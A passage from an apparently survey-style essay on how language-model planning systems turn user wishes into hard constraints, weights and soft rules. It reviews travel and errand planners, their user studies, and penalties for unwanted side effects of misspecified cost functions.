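In *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools*, Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use the language model only to produce hard constraints. The model breaks the request into steps, such as putting the last journey on the third day, and turns each step into code. A satisfiability solver then either finds a plan that meets every constraint or proves that none exists. On TravelPlanner, a benchmark of trips within the United States, the best version met all the constraints for 93.9% of 1,000 test requests. OpenAI's o1-preview, planning without a solver, did so for 10%. All the models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier.

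This works well for "three days" or "under $1,500". For "a relaxed day with good food", the language model has to invent conditions that the solver can check, or leave the wish out. The system plans one attraction and three restaurant meals a day unless the user asks for something else, so "relaxed" might become "one attraction a day". A day would then count as relaxed even if its one attraction were two hours' drive away. "Good food" might become "restaurants rated at least 4.5". The solver would then reject a restaurant rated 4.4 next door to the hotel, and would treat restaurants rated 4.5 and 4.9 as equally good.

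If the conditions conflict, the solver identifies which ones, and the language model suggests a change, such as a bigger budget or a different city. The user can accept it, reject it or propose something else. This process produced a workable plan for 81.6% of the impossible requests in one set of 39 and 91.7% in another set of 12, averaged over several ways a user might react. The system asks about trade-offs only when no plan exists. If the only restaurant rated 4.5 adds two hours of driving and the day has room for it, the system includes the drive without asking the user.

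Newer systems can still treat preferences as constraints. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest*, improved on earlier TravelPlanner results, but their language model puts explicit requirements and implicit preferences into a single set of constraints. Other systems optimise, such as TRIP-PAL, described in Gao and Wu's (2026) survey *LLMs for Human Mobility*. In TRIP-PAL, a language model prepares the problem and an automated planner finds the plan with the highest total utility when there isn't time to visit everything.

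### LLMAP: estimating the weights from the request

In *LLMAP*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2025) use a language model to turn a user's description of errands, such as going to a bank, a library and a supermarket before seven o'clock, into constraints and weights. The model extracts the types of place, the deadline and any required order. It also estimates two weights that add up to 1, one for the quality of the places and one for keeping the route short. A map service supplies candidate places with their ratings, review counts and opening hours.

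A search algorithm then tries to fit in as many errands as possible. Among routes that complete the same errands, it looks for the one with the highest value of

$$\sum_i a\cdot q(v_i)-b\sum_i t(v_i,v_{i+1})$$

Here $q(v_i)$ stands for the rating and number of reviews of the place at stop $i$, $t$ is the travel time between two stops, and $a$ and $b$ are the weights for quality and distance. The deadline, the opening hours and the order of errands are hard constraints.

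Completing errands has strict priority in this design, so a user can't say that they would skip the bank if it were far away. The weights can still affect which errands get done. For each order of errands, the algorithm finds the route with the highest value and only then checks the deadline and opening hours. If the weight on quality is too high, that route may go to a distant, highly rated supermarket and miss the deadline. The algorithm then rejects this order, even if a nearer supermarket would have left enough time, and may drop an errand as a result.

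To test the estimates, the researchers drew weights at random and had GPT-4o write 1,000 requests that reflected them without stating any numbers. They then used twelve language models, from small open ones to OpenAI's o1, to recover the original information from the requests, testing each model with two kinds of prompt. GPT-4o and o1 identified the types of place and the order of errands almost perfectly, and got the deadline right for 90% to 99% of requests.

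The estimated weights were between 77% and 91% similar to the true ones, where similarity is 1 minus the average error. Crude estimates would score about as well. The true weights were spread evenly over 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, so a program that ignored the request and always answered 0.5 would be off by 0.27 on average and score 73%. A program that sorted every request correctly into low, middle or high, and answered 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, would score 91%, the same as o1, which had the best result.

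The models' estimates come in steps. They barely changed for true weights from 0 to 0.3, clustered around 0.5 for weights from 0.4 to 0.6, and barely changed again from 0.7 upwards. In one example, the true weight on quality was 0.9, and GPT-4o expressed this as a request for places with high ratings "as they are more important today". Sixteen of the 24 estimates were 0.7, and none was 0.9.

A newer model might sort requests more reliably, but it couldn't recover an exact weight that the request doesn't specify. Yuan, Han and colleagues point out that "I am in a hurry" could mean a weight on distance anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9.

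### LLMAP compared with agents and a constraint solver

The researchers also compared LLMAP's routes with those of language-model agents, which receive the request and the map data and write the route themselves. The task was to get from an airport to a university with errands on the way. In the table, LLMAP and the agent both use Gemma-2-9B, a small open model. The two versions of the constraint solver, based on the approach of Hao and colleagues, received the true constraints directly, and the second also had to complete every errand.

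| Method | Errands completed | Route length | Wrong order | Outside opening hours | Average time past deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLMAP | 94% | 29.5 km | 0% | 0% | 0.25 hours |
| Language-model agent | 53% | 53.9 km | 2% | 22% | 0 |
| Constraint solver | 14% | 34.4 km | 3% | 11% | 0.28 hours |
| Constraint solver, all errands required | 100% | 36.7 km | 60% | 22% | 0 |

The first solver's plans mostly went straight to the university, because skipping the errands is an easy way to avoid breaking rules about them. This can happen when a solver is given the constraints but not the purpose of the trip. A satisfiability solver doesn't return plans that break the conditions it has been given, so the violations must come from how the researchers encoded or relaxed the constraints.

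The agents were all small models, with at most nine billion parameters, and they saw only ten candidates for each type of place. In *ChatPlanner*, Yang, Xue and Chen (2026) tested a stronger agent on public transport in London. GPT-5, released in August 2025, could use Google Maps and search the web, but only 18 of its 52 routes were usable. It often gave the map service ambiguous station names or left out part of the journey. ChatPlanner uses a language model to interpret the request and a timetable algorithm to find the route, and 99% of its 73 routes were usable. Agents newer than GPT-5 may make fewer of these mistakes.

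Neither comparison shows that the routes reflected what users cared about. LLMAP's results include the average rating of the places visited, but a user in a hurry may be better off with lower-rated places. The average rating was 4.30 with the true weights and 4.40 with weights from the small model Phi-3-mini, which were only 82% similar to the true ones. A better test would score each route using the true weights of the user it was planned for.

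### LAPPI: scoring places from the user's words

In LLMAP, the language model estimates two weights for the whole trip, whereas *LAPPI* (Kuroki, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4 to score each place separately. The user describes the trip they want, and GPT-4 suggests places and explains why each might suit them. The user picks the ones they like and describes their preferences again. GPT-4 then scores each place from 0 to 10 and estimates how long the visit will take. Google Maps supplies the walking times, and the user enters a limit for the whole trip.

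A solver chooses a round trip that maximises

$$\lambda_v\sum_i x_i\,s_i-\lambda_t\sum_i x_i\,(d_i+\tau_i)$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if the route includes the walk to place $i$ and the visit there, $s_i$ is the place's score, $d_i$ is the length of the visit, and $\tau_i$ is the walking time. The total time must stay within the limit. The researchers set $\lambda_v$ to 1 and $\lambda_t$ to 0.1. If the user doesn't like the result, they can add places or reword their preferences and run the solver again.

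In this formula, the traveller's wish for "good food" can raise the scores of restaurants and markets, while "relaxed" can lengthen the visits. But the solver can still raise the total by filling the day. If times are in hours, as the prompt for visit times specifies, an extra one-hour stop with a score of 3 adds 3 − 0.1 = 2.9. A traveller who wants an empty afternoon has to lower the time limit.

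The estimated visit times can matter as much as the scores. In the study's routes, the scores average about 8.5 per place, probably because users had already removed places that didn't interest them. If most scores are this high, the solver gains most by fitting in more places. It would choose two one-hour stops with scores of 7 each over a two-hour museum with a score of 10, if the walking times were the same. If GPT-4 had estimated one hour for the museum, the solver could have included it and one of the other stops.

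In the user study, 12 people planned day trips on foot in cities they had never visited. They used two versions of LAPPI, one with a single language model and one with two, and also planned a trip with Google Maps, Google Search and ChatGPT. They had 20 minutes to plan each trip.

Participants rated both versions of LAPPI as significantly more efficient and easier to use than the ordinary tools. They were also more confident that their plan was good, and thought that the suggested places reflected their preferences better. However, their ratings of how well the final plan reflected their preferences did not differ significantly. The median ratings for LAPPI were 6 and 5.5 out of 7, and the ordinary tools were rated about as highly. With only 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

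LAPPI's clearest advantage was keeping to the time limit. All 24 of its plans stayed within it, while four of the 12 plans made with ordinary tools ran over ten hours. The researchers also gave GPT-4 the same places, scores and times and asked it to find the routes itself. Its routes had an average total score of 27.9, compared with 38.8 and 36.5 for the two versions of LAPPI. This comparison shows that the solver is better at maximising the scores, but not that the scores, which GPT-4 had assigned, were right.

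### Whether the scores are stable

A useful weight shouldn't change when the user rephrases a request. Hao and colleagues found that their system handled paraphrased prompts well, but it doesn't use preference weights. The published evidence on systems that do is mostly indirect.

Because LLMAP assigns weights in steps, many small changes in wording would probably leave the estimate in the same band and make no difference. A change that moved a request into the next band could shift the weight from 0.5 to 0.7. The choice of language model also matters. In the example with a true weight of 0.9, the 24 estimates ranged from 0.5 to 1.

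Models can also misinterpret the wording of a request. One user asked LLMAP to "quickly" find a route, and the system interpreted this as a request for a short route. Another request mentioned a supermarket and then a library, and some models added a hard constraint to visit them in that order, which the user had not asked for.

In a study by Yang and colleagues, twelve participants each wrote ten travel requests without knowing which preferences the system covered. They then used written guidelines and examples to score their own requests from 0 to 1 for the importance of accessibility, avoiding crowds, safety and sightseeing. Three other people scored the same requests with the same guidelines. Agreement between all the scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.81 across the four preferences, where 1 is perfect. People can therefore score somebody else's request fairly consistently if they share a definition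 of the scale.

Without examples, two small language models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, gave scores that were off by about 0.41 on average and had almost no relation to the participants' scores. Training the models on example requests and including five similar examples in each prompt reduced the average errors to 0.10 and 0.13. But the researchers had chosen the scores in the examples, guided by studies of how people travel, so the models learned the researchers' scale.

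This scale includes assumptions about people. In the training data, "I go to the office" stands for a daily commuter, with scores of 0.7 for avoiding crowds and 0.7 for safety. ChatPlanner ignores any score below 0.6 and uses at most the two highest, so someone who only mentions going to the office could get routes chosen partly because they are safer and less crowded.

A score of 0.5 leads one system to ignore a preference and another to act on it. Yang and colleagues set their cut-off at 0.6 because scores averaged around 0.5 in a test of 30 requests that gave only a start, a destination and a time. In *Constraint-Aware Route Recommendation from Natural Language via Hierarchical LLM Agents* (2025), 0.5 is the weight for a moderately important preference, and the system minimises distance alone if the user states no preferences.

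### Whether the scores share a scale with time and money

Like the visitor's ratings for interest, these scores need an exchange rate before a planner can weigh them against time. Suppose LLMAP weights quality at 0.7 and distance at 0.3, and is choosing between a restaurant rated 4.8 that is 25 minutes away and one rated 4.3 that is 5 minutes away. The table shows the value of each choice with travel time in minutes and in hours, ignoring the number of reviews to keep the arithmetic simple.

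| Restaurant | Value in minutes | Value in hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rated 4.8, 25 minutes away | 3.36 − 7.5 = −4.14 | 3.36 − 0.125 = 3.235 |
| Rated 4.3, 5 minutes away | 3.01 − 1.5 = 1.51 | 3.01 − 0.025 = 2.985 |

With the same request and weights, the planner picks the nearer restaurant if travel time is measured in minutes and the better-rated one if it is measured in hours. Whoever decides how to scale the ratings and travel times therefore influences the trade-off as much as the language model does.

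In LAPPI, Kuroki and colleagues fixed the trade-off between time and score for all users. If times are in hours, each hour subtracts a tenth of a point, so an eight-hour trip loses 0.8 points, less than a single step on the scoring scale. They intended the time term only to break ties between routes with similar scores. A user can tell GPT-4 to raise or lower the scores, but the deduction per hour stays the same.

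Neither LLMAP nor LAPPI assigns a weight to money. LLMAP's map data covers ratings, reviews, locations and opening hours, and LAPPI can't yet act on a comment like "I might run out of money". These experiments therefore don't show whether a language model can weigh interest, time and money on a single scale.

ChatPlanner mostly avoids the problem by using the scores to decide which criteria to consider. It then looks for routes that no other route beats on one criterion without being worse on another, and shows the user all of them. A slower route with step-free access and a faster one with stairs can both appear, and the user decides whether the access is worth the extra time. However, the researchers generated the stations' crowding and safety levels at random, so the study can't show whether the routes were safer or quieter.

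### Whether a user would notice an error

A user can see when a system leaves out the library, but a wrong weight is harder to notice. If the system sets the weight on quality to 0.7 instead of 0.9, the route still looks sensible but has slightly lower ratings, and the user would have to see the other route to know what they had missed.

When a language model's output is in the wrong format, LLMAP falls back on an empty list of errands and weights of 0.5 each. This produces both kinds of error. A route without stops is obviously wrong, but a weight of 0.5 looks like any other estimate. Users can correct the system in conversation, as the user who only wanted a quick answer did. Yuan, Han and colleagues demonstrate such corrections but don't measure how often people notice that a correction is needed.

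In LAPPI's study, participants became more confident in their plans, but the plans didn't clearly match their preferences any better, which gives some reason for concern. Participants may have been right to feel more confident, since the routes kept to time. But one of them wanted to know why the system had left out certain places, and LAPPI couldn't explain. A place could be missing because of a low score, a long estimated visit or a long walk, and each would need a different correction.

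Explaining the trade-offs might help. The system in *Constraint-Aware Route Recommendation from Natural Language via Hierarchical LLM Agents* describes what each route gains and loses, for example that a faster route misses the scenic waterfront. A planner could also calculate how much granting a wish worsens the plan, as in the warehouse example, and tell the user that the better restaurant adds 20 minutes. Most people would find that easier to judge than a weight of 0.7.

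### SimGuide: different priorities for different parts of life

A person's weights can also depend on why they are travelling. Someone may want the earliest flight for a work trip and the cheapest one for a family holiday. *SimGuide* (Shah, 2026) stores a separate profile for each part of a user's life, such as work, family or health. Each profile contains priorities weighted from 0 to 1 and constraints marked hard or soft. For example, a user might refuse flights that leave after 8 p.m. but only prefer to arrive before a nine o'clock meeting.

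When several profiles apply to a task, SimGuide ranks them. Every hard constraint still holds, and the best plan maximises

$$\sum_k\frac{1}{r_k}\Big(\sum_{i\in M_k}w_i-\lambda n_k\Big)$$

where $r_k$ is the rank of profile $k$, $M_k$ contains the priorities from that profile that the plan satisfies, $w_i$ is the weight of each, $n_k$ is the number of soft constraints the plan breaks, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each. Priorities from the second profile count half as much as those from the first. Two family priorities with weights of 0.9 then add up to 0.9 and outweigh a single work priority of 0.8, although work ranks first.

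In the experiments, a language model writes the plan, and no solver maximises this formula. The model's prompt contains the profiles and an instruction to settle conflicts in order of priority. Under strict priority, the work wish in this example would take precedence, so following the instruction can produce a different plan from maximising the formula.

Shah tested several ways of presenting the information, using 47 tasks and nine invented users. The table shows scores for how well the plans followed the users' preferences, where 1 is perfect.

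| Information in the prompt | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.353 | 0.461 | 0.535 |
| Five similar past decisions | 0.500 | 0.623 | 0.810 |
| Separate profiles, no priority rule | 0.501 | 0.722 | 0.887 |
| One merged profile | 0.605 | 0.764 | 0.924 |
| Separate profiles with priority rule | 0.710 | 0.828 | 0.954 |

Shah credits both the separate profiles and the priority rule for the best results. However, all three models did worse with separate profiles and no rule than with one merged profile, so the evidence for the rule is stronger. No test removed only the numerical weights, so it isn't clear whether they made any difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, already had perfect scores on 35 of the 47 tasks, which leaves newer models little room to improve. A language model assigned the scores, and a second judge often disagreed with it.

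An earlier version of the study reported that adding examples of past decisions to each constraint always helped, but the software had been filling in missing data with plausible-looking text. After Shah corrected this, the benefit was clear only for Llama. If a researcher can miss such an error while analysing the results, a traveller looking at one itinerary probably would too.

### WorldTravel: planning without the soft constraints

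If a language model writes the plan itself, soft preferences might distract it from the hard constraints. In *WorldTravel*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 150 trips in five European cities. Each trip had at least ten constraints, such as timed museum tickets, opening hours and minimum visit times. The models used tools to look up the details and then wrote an itinerary. In a second run, the researchers told the models to ignore the soft constraints.

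| Model | Feasible plans, all constraints | Feasible plans, hard constraints only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 32.7% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 16.7% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.7% | 17.3% |
| Doubao 1.8 Pro | 8.7% | 18.0% |

For GPT-5.2, the difference was one trip, 50 instead of 49. Doubao improved more, from 13 trips to 27. When the models had to read the details from screenshots of web pages, the changes ranged from a drop of 2 percentage points to a gain of 6. Most of the difficulty was in the timetable. Across the ten models in the main test, an average of 36.3% of plans were feasible for trips with six or seven hard constraints, but only 3.4% were for trips with ten or eleven. People managed about 78% on a sample of 30 trips. These models were current at the start of 2026, and newer ones may do considerably better.

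The "soft" constraints in this test were calculating the correct price and choosing the hotel that matched the user's description. These were also unusual, because both have a right answer and neither competes with the timetable. A wish for a relaxed day would compete with it, because a longer lunch can mean missing the last museum entry. *WorldTravel* therefore doesn't show how well language models balance such a wish against the rest of the day.

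## What people do when they can mark a wish as hard or soft

A system can have users mark how much each wish matters to them, rather than have a language model guess this when it estimates weights. *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) gave users a slider for how strictly each rule should apply. *U-Define*, the May 2026 follow-up by most of the same researchers, replaced the slider with two labels, hard and soft.

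### What a slider setting did

In VeriPlan, a language model writes the plan, and a separate program called a model checker tests every state in it against formal rules. The system extracts these rules from the user's request, translates them into temporal logic, and shows them to the user in ordinary English for approval. The user then sets a slider for each rule, where 100% makes the rule hard. If the model checker reports violations, the language model gets up to two more attempts.

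In the paper's example, a counsellor has to bring three family members from a waiting room to a counselling room. The counsellor can escort only one person at a time and must not leave certain pairs alone together, because they might argue. The user starts with every rule at 100%. When the first few plans fail, the user lowers one rule to 50%, thinking the counsellor might be able to escort two people at once.

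VeriPlan checks a plan against only a sample of the rules, and a rule with a lower setting, such as this 50%, is less likely to be in the sample. If the plan breaks a soft rule in the sample, the user gets a warning but the plan still counts as valid. If a 50% setting gave a rule an even chance of being sampled, the same plan could produce a warning on one run and none on the next. The setting is not a penalty, and it doesn't measure how much time or trouble the user would accept to keep to the rule.

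Twelve people tried VeriPlan with and without the sliders, on tasks such as scheduling a week or cooking for a dinner party. They rated the full version more useful than the one without sliders, though the difference was only just significant (p = 0.047). Differences in satisfaction, ease of use and perceived quality weren't significant. Ten said the sliders helped them express their needs, but four couldn't tell what a given percentage would do.

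Six participants also used the sliders to correct GPT-4, the language model in both systems. They raised the setting for rules it kept missing and lowered it for rules it already followed. A setting of 90% could therefore mean that a rule mattered a lot to the user, or that GPT-4 was bad at following it. A planner that used these settings as weights would give too much weight to the rules GPT-4 was bad at following.

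VeriPlan's numbers had no fixed effect for users to learn, so the study leaves open whether people can put numbers on their wishes. "Would you pay 8 to see the gallery?" is a clearer question than "How strict is this rule, from 0 to 100%?" But *Assigning Course Schedules* (2018) gives other evidence that weights are hard to supply. It found that small changes in weights could reorder a student's possible timetables, and called it "utopian" to expect students to adjust weights for up to 50 groups per course.

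*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) notes that people usually find it much harder to state weights than to rank what matters to them. Yet its system predicted people's preferences less accurately from rankings than from learned weights, so the weights people struggle to state contain useful information.

In *Personalization of Dataset Retrieval Results using a Metadata-based Data Valuation Method* (2024), participants had trouble comparing a dataset's qualities two at a time, so the researchers gave them a slider from 0 to 10 for each quality. Choosing between two finished plans may be easier than comparing two abstract qualities.

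### Two labels and two kinds of check

Lee and colleagues noticed that VeriPlan's users mostly thought in rough levels of priority, and that most found these levels sufficient. U-Define therefore has users write rules in their own words and label each one only as hard or soft. For a family trip to Venice, a hard rule might be that the children wear flotation devices in the water, and a soft rule might be that the trip has a relaxed pace.

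One language model translates the hard rules into temporal logic. The system turns the translation back into English so that the user can accept or delete it. GPT-4, told to follow all the rules, then writes three plans. The model checker looks for violations of the hard rules. GPT-4 rates each plan from one to five stars for how well it fits the soft rules and explains the rating. The user picks a plan, then comments on it or changes the rules to get a revised version.

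The system ranks the three plans only by how many hard rules they break, and stars do not break ties. A plan with no violations and two stars ranks above one with one violation and five stars. Soft wishes can influence the language model as it writes, but they never become costs, and no program searches for the plan that satisfies them best.

Soft rules are useful for wishes that are hard to formalise. A user can ask for a relaxed pace without defining it, matching it to a term in the planner's vocabulary or deciding what it is worth in euros. One participant valued soft rules for "aligning vibes", a goal that would be difficult to write in PDDL.

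However, the system can't weigh a wish against its cost. Suppose the day-trip visitor marks the station as hard and the museum and gallery as soft. The judge could reasonably give the plan with both visits five stars, because it satisfies both soft rules. With the visitor's weights, that plan has a net benefit of 4, lower than the 6 for seeing only the museum. The user could add a soft rule about keeping costs down, but the judge would then have to decide how much cost is too much.

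Without weights, users also have to find a good combination of wishes themselves. In *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations*, six planning researchers chose which wishes to make hard in each round, and the rest stayed soft. Almost all began with a set of hard wishes that no plan could satisfy. Each wish had a known value, and the best possible total was 14. The three researchers who could ask why a plan left something out all reached 9, and the other three averaged 7.3. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, people planning a family's afternoon also chose the hard goals by hand, and most fell short of the best total.

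### How reliable the hard rules were

U-Define's model checker tests a translated rule against a translated plan, so a mistake in either translation can make the result wrong. The researchers checked the rule translations by comparing the system's formulas with their own for 36 rules that participants had marked as hard. The text of the paired formulas was 83% similar on average.

This figure depends on how many characters would have to change to turn one formula into the other, so it doesn't show how many rules had the right meaning. For a rule requiring children to pack long-sleeved shirts, the researchers used the name `pack_long_sleeve_shirts` and the system used `pack_long_sleeve_shirts_for_air_conditioned_spaces`. The names mean much the same thing, but by this kind of measure they are only 46% similar. `G(!children_alone)` means the children are never alone. Without the exclamation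 mark, it means they are always alone, yet the two formulas are 94% similar.

Thirteen of the errors were wrong names for facts. Even the ones that look trivial matter, because the checker can't match a rule to a plan that uses a different name for the same thing. Four other translations left out symbols for "and" or "or". In one of these, a rule that the cook must get a snack while cooking became a rule that the cook must get a snack at some point. The researchers found no mistakes in the symbols for "always", "eventually" and "until".

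Translations of the plans were 97% similar to the researchers' versions, but this test covered only three plans. A small model, LLaMA 7B, translated the rules after the researchers trained it for the task. Current models would probably make fewer mistakes, but confirming this would require a test of meaning.

### Twelve everyday users

In a test of the labels, 12 people planned a family trip, a wedding or a dinner party. Each person used four versions of U-Define in random order: the full system, hard rules only, soft rules only, and no separate rules. The table compares the full system with the other three.

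| Full system compared with | Usefulness | Satisfaction | Rounds of corrections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard rules only | Higher (p = 0.007) | Higher (p = 0.04) | More (p < 0.001) |
| Soft rules only | No significant difference | No significant difference | Fewer (p = 0.02) |
| No separate rules | Higher (p < 0.001) | Higher (p = 0.005) | Fewer (p < 0.001) |

The number of corrections is hard to interpret. People made the fewest with hard rules only, but this version was less popular than the full system. Each run of the model checker took about three minutes, so a 15-minute session allowed only about five runs. Participants entered their main requirements and then changed little. With soft rules only, feedback came quickly and people tried more combinations, but they also spent rounds fixing wishes that the plans had missed.

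The two labels came with different checkers, so the study can't separate the effect of calling a wish soft from the effect of getting a quick answer. Participants rated how good the plans seemed, but nobody measured whether the full system's plans satisfied more of their wishes. With only 12 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between the full system and soft rules alone.

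In interviews, all 12 participants valued the distinction between hard and soft rules, and nine entered their hard rules first, then used soft rules to adjust the plan. They tolerated a missed soft rule but not a missed hard one. Six were frustrated when the system misinterpreted a hard rule or failed to detect that a plan broke it. The paper recommends using hard rules sparingly for this reason.

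Five participants changed wishes from soft to hard after seeing a plan that didn't satisfy those wishes well enough. If a planner has weighed a wish against its cost and left it out, a user who then makes it hard is saying that it is worth that cost. But in U-Define, the language model may have overlooked the wish. Making it hard may then only repeat the request, much like raising a slider in VeriPlan, so it doesn't necessarily show that the wish has become more important to the user.

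A planner would still satisfy the newly hard wish no matter what else the plan had to give up, as with the gallery in the day trip, so a system could show the user what would be lost before accepting the new label.

Participants found the stars less useful. Five complained that the explanations were wordy or read like opinions, and five said the explanations had little influence on which plan they chose. One asked how a plan could get five stars when it broke hard rules. The stars were designed to cover only the soft rules, but the participant read them as a rating of the whole plan. A list of the wishes each plan satisfied would have avoided this confusion and been easier to act on.

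### Six professionals

The researchers also asked six professionals to try U-Define on planning tasks from their own work. Three worked in university administration. The others were a grant accountant, an interior designer and a construction superintendent with 32 years' experience. Their tasks included organising a graduation ceremony and scheduling a bathroom renovation.

They relied mainly on hard rules, which they used for budgets, deadlines, regulations and the order of work. They found soft rules harder to put into words and often left them blank, but three found them useful for minor choices, such as how to set the tables for different audiences.

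People can leave a field blank even when they have a preference. All six participants had trouble remembering and entering even their hard rules, because they normally followed many of them without thinking. Each session lasted only about an hour, and four of the six simplified their tasks, partly to save time. If a planner turned their answers into a cost function, every preference they left out would get a weight of zero.

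Some of the missing rules were ordinary professional knowledge. The system took "one year" to mean 12 months when the user meant a nine-month academic year, and it allowed a week to install a toilet, which normally takes a day. Other rules couldn't be expressed in the checker's temporal logic, which could handle "paint the walls before installing the toilet" but not a budget of $3,500 or a permit that takes a month. A planner that supports numbers and time could handle these.

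Labels can also hide how strict a rule is. If the designer's client would accept a bill of $3,510 for a much better bathroom, the budget is a preference with a very high weight, but with only two labels the designer will probably still call it hard. A sample of six people from a university's mailing lists and personal contacts can't show how common this is, or whether professionals in general have less use for soft rules.

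### Wishes that appear while people plan

U-Define's users could change a wish's label at any time, but they first had to know they had the wish. A September 2026 study by Sun and colleagues looked at how travellers' wishes arise and change. In interviews, eight travellers described how they had planned a recent trip, then spent about half an hour with each of two AI tools, thinking aloud while exploring somewhere they wanted to go. Nine travel agents, with between two and more than 40 years' experience, talked through plans they had made for clients.

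The researchers identified 11 recurring actions in the transcripts, such as discovering a preference, clarifying it, or putting off a decision. They also sorted constraints and preferences by whether they came from the destination, the traveller, or the way the parts of the plan fit together.

Some wishes began with something a traveller happened to see. One traveller saw a picture of red maple leaves while browsing suggestions for Japan, and looked for places where the leaves would still be red on the planned dates. Another changed the dates of a trip to catch the whale-watching season. A system that had asked for fixed dates at the start would have ruled out that change.

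Other wishes became more precise. A parent looking for child-friendly restaurants rejected one that a reviewer called the noisiest they had ever been to, because the noise would probably scare the child. The parent had wanted a suitable restaurant from the start, but didn't know to check for noise until reading the review. Travel agents ask questions to bring out such details. When a client says they like hiking, one agent asks whether they mean an easy paved path or a dirt track through the mountains.

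A wish could also constrain the rest of the plan. One traveller wanted to watch the sunset in a park, so other activities had to fit around the time of the sunset. Bookings have a similar effect. Agents often book flights and other scarce items early, before they sell out or prices rise. Once a traveller has booked a hotel, its location limits what else fits into each day, even if they were almost indifferent between two hotels beforehand.

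Some decisions were better left open. A traveller who had faced long queues at restaurants on an earlier trip planned to choose places to eat on the spot. Agents prepared alternatives so that group members could do different things.

The AI tools in the study often narrowed the options too early. One traveller learned from an ordinary web search that a destination had a famous zoo, and said they would never have found it through the AI tool's personalised suggestions. Another had to choose keywords at the start and wondered whether adding a new interest would mean starting over. When a traveller mentioned a general interest in museums, one tool scheduled four museum visits in three days. A cost function with a separate reward for each museum could do the same.

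These complaints concern tools from 2024. The participants came from the researchers' networks and an industry catalogue, and the agents have a professional interest in making their questions seem valuable. The interviews show that wishes can change in these ways, but not how often they do or how much a plan improves when a system adapts to the changes.

### What this means for a cost function fixed in advance

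A system that only learns weights can't account for most of these changes. It could ask the traveller to compare many temples and gardens and never learn about the maple leaves, because its model has no facts about them. Different changes require different edits to the planning model.

| Change | Example | What the planning model needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A new wish appears | Red maple leaves | Facts about where and when the leaves are red, and a weighted preference |
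| A wish becomes more precise | A restaurant that won't scare the child | A new condition, perhaps with the same weight |
| A plan doesn't satisfy a wish | A soft rule that the user makes hard | A higher weight or a hard constraint, if the system had understood the wish |
| A choice becomes a commitment | A booked hotel | A new starting situation |
| A decision has to wait | Dinner on the second day | Time and money set aside, with the restaurant left open |

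A cost function is still useful. Once the user has settled on a version of their wishes, a planner can search the combinations. The user can then look at the plan and what each wish requires giving up, change the wishes and run the planner again, as Smith suggested for the Mars rover teams. Weights from earlier rounds are worth keeping, but they may need checking when the user learns more about the options.

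Sun and colleagues propose showing each wish next to the plan and letting the traveller mark it as strict, negotiable or exploratory. When the traveller changes a wish, the system would update the itinerary and highlight any parts that no longer work. *U-Define* suggests something similar, with high, medium and low priorities. A planner could treat such levels as strict priority tiers. Neither group has tested its proposal.

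Sometimes the price of relaxing a constraint is already known. If the traveller can cancel the hotel for €50, the planner can treat the booking as a soft constraint and cancelling as an action that costs €50. It will then recommend cancelling only if a different hotel improves the rest of the trip by more than €50.

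## Costs that omit or misprice what the user cares about

Users can only label or weight the wishes they think of. Leaving a wish out of the cost function has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero, so the planner will give up that wish for any reduction in cost, however small.

Suppose a household robot with muddy wheels has to bring in firewood as quickly as possible. Going across the carpet takes 9 minutes and going round it takes 10. Cleaning the carpet afterwards would take the user 30 minutes, but the user never thought to mention the carpet.

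| Route | Cost in the planning model | Cost including the cleaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Across the carpet | 9 | 39 |
| Round the carpet | 10 | 10 |

The planner sends the robot across the carpet, which saves one minute but creates half an hour of cleaning. Any weight above 1 on a clean carpet would have prevented this, so a rough number would have been enough if the user had thought to include the carpet.

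A better planner would still cross the carpet, because that plan has the lowest cost. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) addresses this kind of side effect, which would occur even if an oracle supplied the best possible behaviour for the stated objective. Better planning can even make things worse. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, establish conditions under which pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes provably leads to catastrophe, while simple or random behaviour is safe.

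### Penalising unnecessary changes

One response is to penalise every change that the user didn't ask for. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022) add a soft goal for every fact outside the user's goal, so that each should be as true or false at the end of the plan as it was at the start. They use Keyder and Geffner's compilation, with a penalty of 1 for each fact that changed. If the model has a fact for "carpet clean", crossing a clean carpet and leaving it dirty adds 1 to the cost, although nobody mentioned the carpet.

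The original actions have zero cost in this compilation, so the planner would add a two-hour detour to avoid one change. A modeller could restore the original costs but would then need to choose weights for the changes. With a cost of 1 per change and 1 per minute, the two firewood routes would tie at 10.

Counting changes also treats a broken vase and a moved chair alike. Klassen and colleagues therefore tried penalising changes that get in others' way. In their example, a robot truck leaks oil on every square it touches as it drives to a factory. Animals can't enter oily squares. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to reach a fountain. The direct route blocks all three goals, but the truck can clean up to three squares. If it cleans the right ones, it blocks only the beaver's way to the wood. The raccoon can still reach the fountain, though not by the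 path it had planned.

To find such plans, the compiled problem saves the state in which the truck finishes. The planner then tries to reach each animal's goal with that animal's own actions, starting each attempt from the saved state. If it can't reach a goal, it adds that goal's weight to the plan's cost. The weight can be the probability that the next animal to act will have this goal, in which case the best plan is the one least likely to block that animal's goal. Another version of the compilation checks whether the animals' existing plans would still work.

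Klassen and colleagues tested these methods on the truck problem and on adapted competition problems about air travel, floor painting and storage. The table gives their total results for ten problems. It leaves out two more that only add irrelevant objects to one of the ten. A dash means they didn't report the figure.

| What the planner minimises | Facts changed | Others' plans blocked (of 52) | Others' goals blocked (of 27) |
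| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary planning | 77 | 40 | 6 |
| Changed facts | 50 | 33 | 4 |
| Blocked plans | – | 11 | – |
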